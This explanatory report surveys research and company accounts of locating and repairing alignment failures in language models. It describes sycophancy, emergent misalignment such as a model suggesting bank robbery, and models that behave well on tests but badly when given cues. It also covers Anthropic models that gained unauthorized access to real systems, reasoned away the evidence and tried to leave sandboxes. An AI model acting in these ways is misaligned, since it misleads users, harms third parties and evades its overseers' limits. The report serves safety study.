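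The toxicity ratings picked out four entirely different source models, and removing those cut harmful answers by 60%. The failure therefore didn't come from one small group of models. Xiao and Aranguri report no comparison with four source models chosen at random, so losing that much preference data may explain part of both reductions.

The reported margins of error cover differences between prompts but not between training runs. Models retrained with randomly chosen pairs removed gave harmful answers between 6.67% and 8.18% of the time, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better. The fall to below 3% is too large for this variation to explain.

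### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

The same attribution method had little success with sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 3 7B, a later model from AllenAI, by telling it in various ways that it was wrong on 1,000 factual questions it had answered correctly. The model abandoned the correct answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after.

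The preference data contained no obvious examples of this behaviour. Only 4% of the pairs came from conversations with more than one exchange, and a user corrected a fact in only 11 pairs. In those 11, the user typically wanted the model to add something it had missed. Blank and colleagues used Xiao and Aranguri's method to filter out as many as 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 pairs, but sycophancy fell only slightly.

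The method might have missed the responsible examples, so Blank and colleagues used another selection method to pick the pairs that should make a model most sycophantic. In the part of the data that contributed most to the problem, training on the selected pairs produced hardly more sycophancy than training on random pairs. This makes a hidden set of bad examples less likely.

In that part of the data, the large model Qwen3-32B wrote all the accepted responses and the small model Qwen3-0.6B wrote all the rejected ones. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in to pushback. Its responses to ordinary prompts looked harmless, but training on the difference between the two models passed on its sycophancy as well as its quality.

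Reversing the labels, so that the tiny model's responses became the accepted ones, reduced how often the trained model gave in from 35% to 0.6%. Across 15 models trained on responses from different pairs of source models, the ratio between the two source models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy.

OLMo 3's sycophancy therefore comes from many examples, but developers can still trace it to the choice of which models write the responses. Reversing the labels isn't a practical fix because it would teach a model to prefer a much weaker model's answers. Mixing responses from many models is more realistic. Training only on pairs that GPT-4.1 had selected from 23 models caused less than half of the increase in sycophancy.

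The two OLMo studies are good evidence that localized causes are easier to fix, at least when the fix is to remove examples. One attribution method worked well on a failure with visibly bad examples and poorly on one without them. However, the studies used different models and datasets, which could also explain the difference.

### Narrow bad data and broad bad behaviour

Even when a developer knows which dataset caused a failure, that dataset may also have changed the model's behavior in areas far from the data's subject. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure computer code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

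*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law, money and other subjects. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

The share of bad data needed to cause misalignment differed by subject. In datasets of 6,000 examples, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was wrong, but not until 75% of the code was insecure. A filter that removed half of the bad examples might therefore stop visible misalignment in one subject but not in another.

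The fastest repair was to fine-tune the model on good data, without removing any of the bad data. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 training steps with four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned, representing a single ambiguous case. Correct health advice, though unrelated to code, worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned after the same number of steps.

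That is one of the quickest published repairs of a broad failure, and it didn't require knowing which examples or weights were responsible. But the repair looked less complete on a wider set of tests than it did on the main score. Every kind of misbehaviour decreased, but some hadn't returned to normal after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues conclude that unrelated good data mainly suppresses the broad misbehaviour and doesn't undo the original training as fully as related data does.

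### Response length and the permanence of the repair

The speed of such repairs may partly reflect accidental features of the data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The misalignment dropped sharply after 40 safe examples. The second round of risky advice didn't bring it back, so the repair seemed to have made the model resistant.

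The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they rewrote the safe answers to a similar length, risky advice could misalign the repaired model again. They also write that most of the apparent rapid repair disappeared once they controlled for length, but their detailed results mainly show that the repair was no longer permanent.

Their experiment covers one model and doesn't show that length explains OpenAI's result. But it illustrates why a developer should match the good and bad examples on everything except the fault before concluding that the good examples fixed it.

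### One direction or several

If bad code and bad medical advice changed a model in the same way, one direction could fix every case. Wang and colleagues found some support for this idea when they used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's features before and after training on bad data. The most influential feature, which they called "toxic persona", responded to text from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

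In all, Wang and colleagues identified ten features that strongly controlled misalignment, several of them related to sarcasm. Different bad datasets activated different combinations. Obviously wrong advice, for example, activated features for satire, and models trained on it gave more absurd answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice.

Soligo and colleagues (2025) made the stronger claim that different bad datasets produce nearly the same direction for misalignment. The directions they calculated in models trained on these datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested the claim on a wider range of data. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice were similar, with an average cosine of 0.77. But the directions from bad medical advice and insecure code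 were essentially unrelated, with an average cosine of −0.04.

The difference seems to depend on format as well as subject. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the average cosine between the directions from bad medical advice and from unpopular tastes in art and music was 0.80 when both datasets were ordinary conversations. When the researchers rewrote the unpopular tastes as computer functions without changing their content, the average fell to −0.12. Converting bad datasets from advice to code, or the reverse, also roughly halved the misalignment they caused.

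Li and colleagues then tried to repair the model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating the model's own misalignment direction lowered this rate to 1.30%, but ablating the direction found in the model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%.

So a fix for one case of emergent misalignment can make another much worse. This result comes from only one pair of datasets in one model, and the main comparison doesn't include a random direction, so it can't separate the harm of ablating the wrong direction from the harm of ablating any direction at all. But the low cosine similarities alone show that a single direction doesn't cover every case.

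Li and colleagues propose instead that misalignment spreads most to prompts that resemble the training data. Before training each model on a bad dataset, they measured the distance in activation space between each of 822 test prompts and the dataset's average prompt. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the trained models gave more malicious answers to the closer prompts (average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice). A repair that looks complete on distant test prompts may therefore have failed on prompts closer to the training data, where the problem is worst.

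### Misbehaviour that returns with the right cue

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with three common remedies for emergent misalignment. In each case, the treated model behaved well on the usual test questions but badly when a prompt contained cues from the bad training data.

The first remedy is to dilute the bad data with good data. The researchers trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and 80% were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when a user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

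Insecure code had a stronger effect. When it made up 20% of the training data and ordinary helpful conversations made up the rest, GPT-4o's misalignment rate on the standard questions stayed below 0.4%. When the researchers told the models to format their answers to the same questions as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1.

The second remedy, OpenAI's, is further training on good data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code and then on as many as 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation, about 70 times as many as in the 35-step repair. Afterwards the models could pass the standard tests, but they still gave misaligned answers to prompts with cues related to code.

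The third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds a statement to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, such as "the user wants insecure code". The aim is for the model to connect the behaviour with that statement instead of adopting it everywhere. This also worked on standard tests, but the statement then became a cue for misalignment, as did harmless statements in a similar form, even some with the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller, but still present, when the model had written its own training responses or when the examples included reasoning.

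All three remedies still reduced misbehaviour, including on prompts with cues. The experiments used small artificial datasets, and commercial training involves far more good data. But the OLMo 2 failure appeared only when users added a formatting instruction, which suggests that conditional misbehaviour can also arise by accident.

These results suggest that removing bad data before training is better than trying to correct its effects afterwards. But a filter would have to be very thorough, because Dubiński and colleagues still found conditional misalignment when only 5% of the training data was insecure code. If half the examples in a dataset are bad and a filter removes 95% of the bad ones and no good ones, almost 5% of the remaining data is still bad.

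### The worst examples differ from model to model

A developer who can't remove every bad example might try to remove the most harmful ones. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested how much this would help. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. They then ranked the examples with influence functions, removed a fifth of them, and retrained the model 12 times for each selection removed.

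Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed the misalignment rate, which was 45%. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. The ranking clearly reflected real differences between the examples, even though they all contained bad advice. But removing the most influential ones did little to fix the model.

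The reason is that the data is redundant, so a small batch of the bad advice can cause misalignment without the rest. Training on a random 5% of the examples, about 295, caused slightly more misalignment than training on all 5,900. Removing the most influential fifth still left 4,720 examples, many times more than enough to cause misalignment.

The rankings didn't carry over well between models either. Rankings from differently trained copies of one model had a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars and sometimes negative for advice about careers and education. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's ranking was generally less effective than using OLMo's own. Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the influence estimates, but a developer still can't assume that a list of harmful examples compiled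 for one model will work for another.

The researchers also looked for a property to explain why some examples do more harm. The most influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but filtering by these properties worked less well than filtering with influence functions.

### Attribution in online reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning uses a fixed dataset, so a developer can at least search it. In online reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training examples as it learns. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested whether attribution could find the answers responsible for a failure in this setting.

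He briefly fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to connect the made-up word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". Then, during the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement learning steps, he gave a large bonus to some of the answers that contained "QZXBT", so he knew exactly which answers had strengthened the habit.

In an earlier version of the experiment, with the bonus available throughout training, he removed the rewarded answers and retrained. The share of test responses showing the habit fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs, while removing the same number of random answers changed nothing. The added part of the habit therefore had a localized cause in the rewarded answers.

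In the main experiment, about 40% of the answers the attribution methods ranked highest had earned the bonus, compared with 9% expected by chance. But Nautiyal got nearly the same result by ranking answers by the size of the weight change in their training step, without using any information about the behaviour. This ranking matched or beat the best attribution method in two of three runs.

The reason is the training algorithm, which has the model write four answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. If all four earn the same reward, the weights don't change. A bonus for one answer makes the rewards differ, so steps with bonuses tend to change the weights more. The attribution methods had mostly found the steps in which the model learned something, but could not identify which answers within those steps were responsible.

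Nautiyal then measured individual answers and corrected for their fluency. He tested only one attribution method this way. It compares the direction of each answer's weight change with the direction that would strengthen the behaviour. Its chance of ranking an answer with "QZXBT" above one without it was 49%, 62% and 63% in the three runs, where 50% is guessing. Ranking by the size of the weight change alone did better in two of the three, scoring 73%, 52% and 74%. When he generated new answers from the second run's model, the attribution method's figure fell from 62% to 53%. A researcher who did only one run could have concluded either that attribution works or that it doesn't, depending on the run.

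These results come from one small model and a planted word that a simple text search would have found. Attribution worked better on single tokens than on whole responses. In all three runs, the weight change from the "QZXBT" token pointed towards the behaviour, but the rest of the response outweighed it. Scoring short passages instead of whole answers might therefore help, though nobody has tested this on a failure such as sycophancy, where no single word accounts for the behaviour.

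## What happened when companies fixed failures in deployed models

Researchers can choose failures that suit their methods, but companies have to deal with whatever their models do. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of three such failures, which don't fit the expectation that a failure with a single cause is easier to fix. OpenAI took only days to reverse a sycophantic update, which it blamed on a combination of changes. It took months to deal with a habit of mentioning goblins, which it traced to one reward signal. Anthropic found no single cause for a more dangerous failure, but the faulty reasoning behind it became less common in later models.

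### A sycophantic update to GPT-4o

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals, which measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. Each signal has a weight, so adding a new one can reduce the influence of the rest. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also included changes meant to make better use of memory (what ChatGPT retains from earlier conversations) and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been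 limiting sycophancy.

Suppose that under the old rewards a candid answer scored 3 points higher than a flattering one, and that each of two changes shifted the difference by 2 points in favour of flattery. Either change alone would leave the candid answer 1 point ahead, but both together would put the flattering answer 1 point ahead, and training would begin to favour it. Testing the changes separately could reveal the shrinking lead, but only with a test that measured sycophancy, which OpenAI's launch process did not include.

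OpenAI's existing tests gave good results, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new reward signal also used these ratings, so a model that had learned to please raters was likely to do well. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Users had the old model back about five days after the rollout began.

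OpenAI did not report retraining the model with one change left out at a time, so its account doesn't show how much each change contributed. The user ratings may have caused most of the problem, which would make the cause more localized than it appears. The rollback didn't depend on knowing this, because restoring the earlier weights removed every change at once.

### What the rollback left in place

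A rollback also discards any improvements in the update, and it returns the model to whatever level of sycophancy it had before. OpenAI evidently didn't consider the rollback enough, because it wrote afterward in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it was still testing new fixes. It planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using their feedback, and to refine its training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy.

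Later scores suggest that OpenAI made progress in reducing its models' underlying tendency toward sycophancy. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, has a page titled *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, where lower scores are better. It lists 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for gpt-5-main and 4 for gpt-5-thinking. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation* gives a change of −0.69 among free users in early live tests of gpt-5-main, which presumably means a 69% fall.

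These figures are apparently OpenAI's own, and Wizwand doesn't identify which version of GPT-4o was the baseline. GPT-5 also differs from GPT-4o in many ways besides its treatment of user ratings, so the drop doesn't show which repair worked.

Sycophancy extends beyond a single update. Cheng, Yu and colleagues tested 11 models for social sycophancy, which they define as excessive protection of a user's self-image, and found consistently high rates. Sycophancy can also come from sources other than user ratings, such as the models that wrote OLMo 3's training responses, and correcting the ratings signal would not affect those sources.

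### One reward signal and a great many goblins

In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem alarming at the time.

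GPT-5.4 used the words even more, which led to a second investigation. This found that most of the mentions were in responses to users who had selected ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so Nerdy responses contained about 78 times as many on average as other responses.

The personality's system prompt, which called for playful language, was part of the explanation. To look for a cause in training, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward signal for the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creature words higher.

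That signal applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training the mentions also rose without it, by nearly the same proportion from a much lower level. OpenAI's explanation is that a style learned under one prompt can carry over to others because the same weights produce every answer.

Reused outputs then spread the habit further. OpenAI takes some of the answers that a model writes during reinforcement learning and reuses them as examples for fine-tuning. If the reward has filled those answers with goblins, the next round of training teaches goblins directly, with or without the Nerdy prompt. The model then writes more of them, and some of its new answers may become examples in turn. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

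The cause was localized at first, but by the time OpenAI identified the reward signal, it had become more distributed and the habit no longer depended on that signal. Deleting the signal would stop it from encouraging new mentions of goblins but would not remove the ones already in the examples.

The evidence that the Nerdy reward started the rise in creature words is good but indirect. Mentions would also rise together across prompts if some other part of training encouraged creature words under every prompt. The cleanest test would be to train the same model with and without the Nerdy reward, but OpenAI reported no such comparison.

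### Why the habit returned in GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned creatures less often. Retiring it could remove only about two thirds of the mentions, because the rest came from responses that didn't use that personality. For a lasting fix, OpenAI deleted the reward signal and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data.

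But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality. Employees who tested GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the habit immediately, so OpenAI added an instruction. According to Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins*, the instruction listed creatures the model must not mention unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. OpenAI also published a command that removes this instruction for users who want the goblins back, so it evidently believed the habit was still in the weights.

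This kind of delay can happen whenever training runs overlap. Suppose a company trains model A from January to April and model B from March to June, using some of A's answers as examples. By the time it traces a fault in A in May, B already has it too. The first model that can avoid the fault starts training in May and, if that also takes four months, isn't ready until the end of August. Until then, the company can only restart B, train it further or suppress the symptom.

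Suppression doesn't always work. A user describes in TidBITS's *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (2026), published six days after OpenAI's account, a long conversation about a presentation in which ChatGPT kept producing lines such as "The spreadsheet goblin is still a goblin." One conversation can't show how common the habit still was.

A quick test can't show that a developer has fixed a model's habit. *Goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an hour of trying to make GPT models mention goblins in simple one-message chats. None did, although traffic on LM Arena, a site where people compare models, showed that the habit was real.

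OpenAI's two repairs differed in speed because of how recent a clean version was and how urgent the problem was, which had little to do with how narrow the causes were. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had an acceptable version from the previous week. The goblin metaphors had built up over several releases, so a clean version would have been many months old. The sycophantic update was also more urgent because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, many of whom asked it for deeply personal advice. Restarting GPT-5.5 to remove some whimsical metaphors would hardly have been justified.

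The narrow cause did make the permanent fix easier to specify. Once OpenAI knew about the Nerdy reward, it could delete one signal and search its data for a list of words. To fix sycophancy, it had to rethink how it used feedback, add evaluations and change how it approved launches.

### Unauthorized actions in cybersecurity tests

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed a fourth incident, from January, which it found in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

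In all four incidents, the instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but an error in the test setup had left a connection open. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked. The open connection was therefore a localized cause outside the model, with an obvious fix.

That fix can't help when testers want a model to use the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on August 4. AISI had deliberately given internet access to Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, and it took unauthorized actions there too.

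Anthropic therefore also looked for a fault in the models. In July it had written that they seemed to attack real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. It withdrew that claim as too strong in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, and instead named two faults. The models showed biased reasoning, explaining away evidence that their actions affected real systems, and they were reckless in pursuing the task. The mix of the two faults varied. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, recognised that its target was real but assumed, without checking, that it had permission.

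In the most worrying case, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly concluded that the system was real in only about 1% of its steps.

Momentum seems to have been a factor. In replays, a reminder about which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of cases when it came immediately before the model's next step, but in 40% when the model had taken three more turns since the reminder.

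### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic then searched its training for the source of the biased reasoning but found no definitive root cause. If reinforcement learning had been rewarding this kind of reasoning, the reasoning should have become more common during training. Instead, its frequency stayed flat or fell in the five models Anthropic checked. In Mythos 5, a classifier flagged 3.4% of episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training.

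This makes it unlikely that a reward steadily strengthened the habit. But training may have preserved a habit that better rewards would have removed. The flagged episodes were also much milder than the incidents. In the most common kind, the model broke a rule because the tests wouldn't check for violations.

Some computer-use tasks resembled the incidents more closely. Flaws in these tasks made the intended solution impossible, and Mythos 5 sometimes tried something reckless or dishonest, arguing that this was acceptable because the website was simulated, as it was in these tasks. It did this in about 0.025% of all its training episodes. Within the affected types of task, the rate fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late in training. The rate was higher, at 0.21%, late in the training of Opus 5, a newer model that reasons with much less bias in tests, so exposure to these tasks can't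 easily explain why Mythos 5 was worse.

The most promising lead was Anthropic's decision to leave out a few training tasks meant to teach models appropriate boundaries. For instance, a task might be impossible, and the model would be rewarded only for accepting that. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without. The one without scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released the version without them and now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake.

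That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tasks, because the released version also had a new penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. In a more informative later experiment, researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and continued its training with a wider range of boundary-teaching tasks. They then scored biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. The average was 5.2 at the midpoint, 4.1 in the released model and 2.8 in the version trained on the wider range of tasks.

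This comparison is the closest any of the three company accounts comes to a controlled test of a repair. It suggests that the right training can reduce the fault even when nobody knows where it came from. It doesn't show that the missing tasks caused the fault, and each kind of training was run only once, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

### How far the newer models have improved

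Anthropic tentatively credits changes in its training for a decline in biased reasoning across its models. The decline hasn't been steady, since the earlier Mythos Preview averaged about 2.4 on the same scale, better than Mythos 5. Anthropic's simulated tests show that how much the decline matters also depends on which behaviour is measured.

| Model | Average biased-reasoning score | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
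|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | About 4.6 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | About 4.6 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | About 4.1 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | About 1.7 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | About 1.6 | 33% | 0% |

(A sandbox is the closed environment in which a model is supposed to stay while it works.)

The two newest models in the table have far lower scores for biased reasoning and tried to leave the sandbox much less often. But they took severely harmful actions somewhat more often than Opus 4.7, whose reasoning was more biased. Opus 4.7's reasoning was about as biased as Mythos 5's, yet it took such actions about a quarter as often, so biased reasoning can't fully explain why Mythos 5 was unusual. Anthropic warns against reading these rates too closely, because an automated auditor tries to provoke each model and the models are right when they conclude that the setting is simulated.

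A follow-up by AISI and Anthropic, dated October 23, examined the incident in AISI's own test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 repeated the harmful behaviour in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. AISI found that Mythos 5 continued even after being told that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. In Anthropic's September replays of a different incident, however, an unambiguous statement that the system was real had always stopped the model from continuing by its original route.

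Later models did much better in another Anthropic test, which gave them a way out of a sandbox and placed useful material outside it. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that the four newest models misused what they found in 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5.

Anthropic's researchers also had trouble explaining this drop, because they don't know whether training or the suspicion of being tested made the newest models careful. In 43% to 67% of scenarios, the newest models' output mentioned that they might be in a test, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older models. If suspicion made them careful, the improvement may not carry over to real work.

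A written description of the sandbox with six rules also reduced escapes, by 68% to 96% depending on the model. Like OpenAI's changes to its system prompts, this requires no retraining. It helped least where escapes were most common, and Mythos 5 still left the sandbox in nearly a quarter of scenarios.

### Who could check the explanations

Companies choose which failures to write about, and a harmless habit with an amusing explanation is easier to publish than a harmful one that nobody could explain. Developers therefore probably find a narrow cause less often than the public record suggests. Three failures at two companies are also too few to show how much the type of cause affected the fix, because the failures differed in other ways, including how urgent they were and whether an older version without the problem existed.

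Outsiders have confirmed some of the behaviour but not the causes. Users saw the flattery and the goblins, and AISI investigated Mythos 5's actions in its own test. To check the causes, outsiders would need access to the reward signals, the training data and the models from different stages of training.

Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, wide access to transcripts and staff for an investigation of at least eight weeks. Two METR reports on Anthropic have appeared since then, but neither contains the results. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's own August report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, though it made no redactions. The other, from November 5, concerns how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's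 research and is separate from the investigation of the incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

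## Retraining against ten failures without locating their causes

Anthropic reduced biased reasoning in Mythos 5 without finding its source. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes an August 2026 experiment that took the same approach to ten failures. AI agents proposed about 1,600 training methods and, for each failure, found at least one that reduced it. The agents knew which behaviour to change but not which weights, examples or rewards had produced it. This is the best evidence so far that a failure can be fixed without first locating its cause. Because all ten failures went through the same procedure, the experiment also allows a rough comparison between narrow and broad failures.

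### How the agents searched

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published methods. Five more agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating four steps:

1. An agent read the survey and a shared leaderboard, then proposed a method.
2. It described the method in a short paper before seeing any results. Other models checked the paper and the code, and rejected any method that used test questions or copied answers from a stronger model.
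3. The agent trained the target, an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters, for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
4. A separate program scored the result on three to five safety tests and three tests of general ability, and all five agents could see the scores.

The winner had to score well on the safety tests without a statistically clear drop in general ability.

### What "safety headroom closed" measures

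Headroom is the gap between a model's original score and a perfect one. For a single test, the share that a method closes is

headroom closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

Llama-3.2-3B, for example, initially scored 0.577 on a test of whether its answers kept to a source document. Raising that score to 0.746 would close 40% of the gap to the maximum score of 1 (0.169 of 0.423).

The overall figure for a failure is the geometric mean of these shares, which for three tests is the cube root of their product. The winning method for sycophancy closed 67.7% of the headroom on a test of feedback on users' work and 33.3% on one about personal conflicts. Its overall score was 26.4%, which implies only about 8% on the third test, where the model has to keep its factual answers when a user suggests different ones. An ordinary average would have been 36%. If any test had shown no improvement,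 the overall score would have been zero.

| Failure | Behaviour tested | Model | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
| Deception | Contradicting its own stated belief under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in the material it is processing | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
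| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request in disguise | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it shouldn't | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
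| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's stated belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

### What the methods changed

Most methods trained a model on its own better answers. Gemma-2-2B can correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia, but it may repeat the error when a document names Sydney. The winning method for deception collected the model's answers to neutral questions and trained it to give the same answers under pressure. It also used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they contained a true statement or a false one. The model had to continue from the true statement and correct the false one, so it couldn't succeed by contradicting everything.

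For power seeking, 95% of the proposals used preference training, mostly DPO. The winning method for sycophancy steered a copy of the model away from sycophancy and trained the original to imitate that copy.

The agents made some use of research on model internals. Many of their jailbreak methods edited the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had found, and the deception method changed only attention weights, on the theory that the MLPs store facts. The experiment shows that nobody had to search for the cause of each failure first, but not that earlier work on locating causes was useless.

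It is uncertain how much the steering helped with sycophancy. When Chen and colleagues allowed only ordinary fine-tuning, with any data the agents could build, the best method closed 4.5% of the headroom. Letting the model also learn from the full probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, without steering, raised this to 18.7%, and removing all the restrictions raised it to 26.4%. The researchers credit this last gain mainly to steering, but each figure comes from one run, and they found elsewhere that repeated runs of the same set-up could differ by more than that gain.

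### What the checks found

Each failure had a test withheld from the agents. The top method on the leaderboard beat the original model on all ten. For the remaining checks, the researchers chose, from the leading methods, the one that did best on the withheld test, then used it to train models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The gains held, though the largest model had only 14 billion parameters.

Passing one withheld test is limited evidence that a repair is general. In a separate experiment, agents working on prompt injection could see their scores on only one test. Their winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that test and 69.4% on the withheld test. On two other prompt injection tests, it closed only 2.0% on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%). The main experiment scored several tests at once, which made such a narrow success less likely.

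The researchers also used Petri, a tool in which one model invents situations and talks to the model under test, and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The selected methods beat the original models on almost every failure in conversations of one, three and five turns, but the size of the improvement varied a great deal. In three-turn conversations, the score for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1, which is 86% of the way to the best possible score. The score for deception fell from 7.5 to 5.7, only 28% of the way, although the same method had achieved 82% of the possible improvement on the tests used to select it. A deception method from the middle of the leaderboard did about as well in the audit, scoring 5.4.

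The ability checks were fairly loose, and a method generally passed unless a score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell with all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The reward-hacking method, which had the best safety result, also lost 10 points on school mathematics. Each drop is within the margin of error for its test, but a fall in instruction-following with all ten methods is hard to attribute to chance.

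### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers with AI safety experience to propose methods. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures and could spend up to eight hours on each. For all seven, the agents' best method beat the researchers' best.

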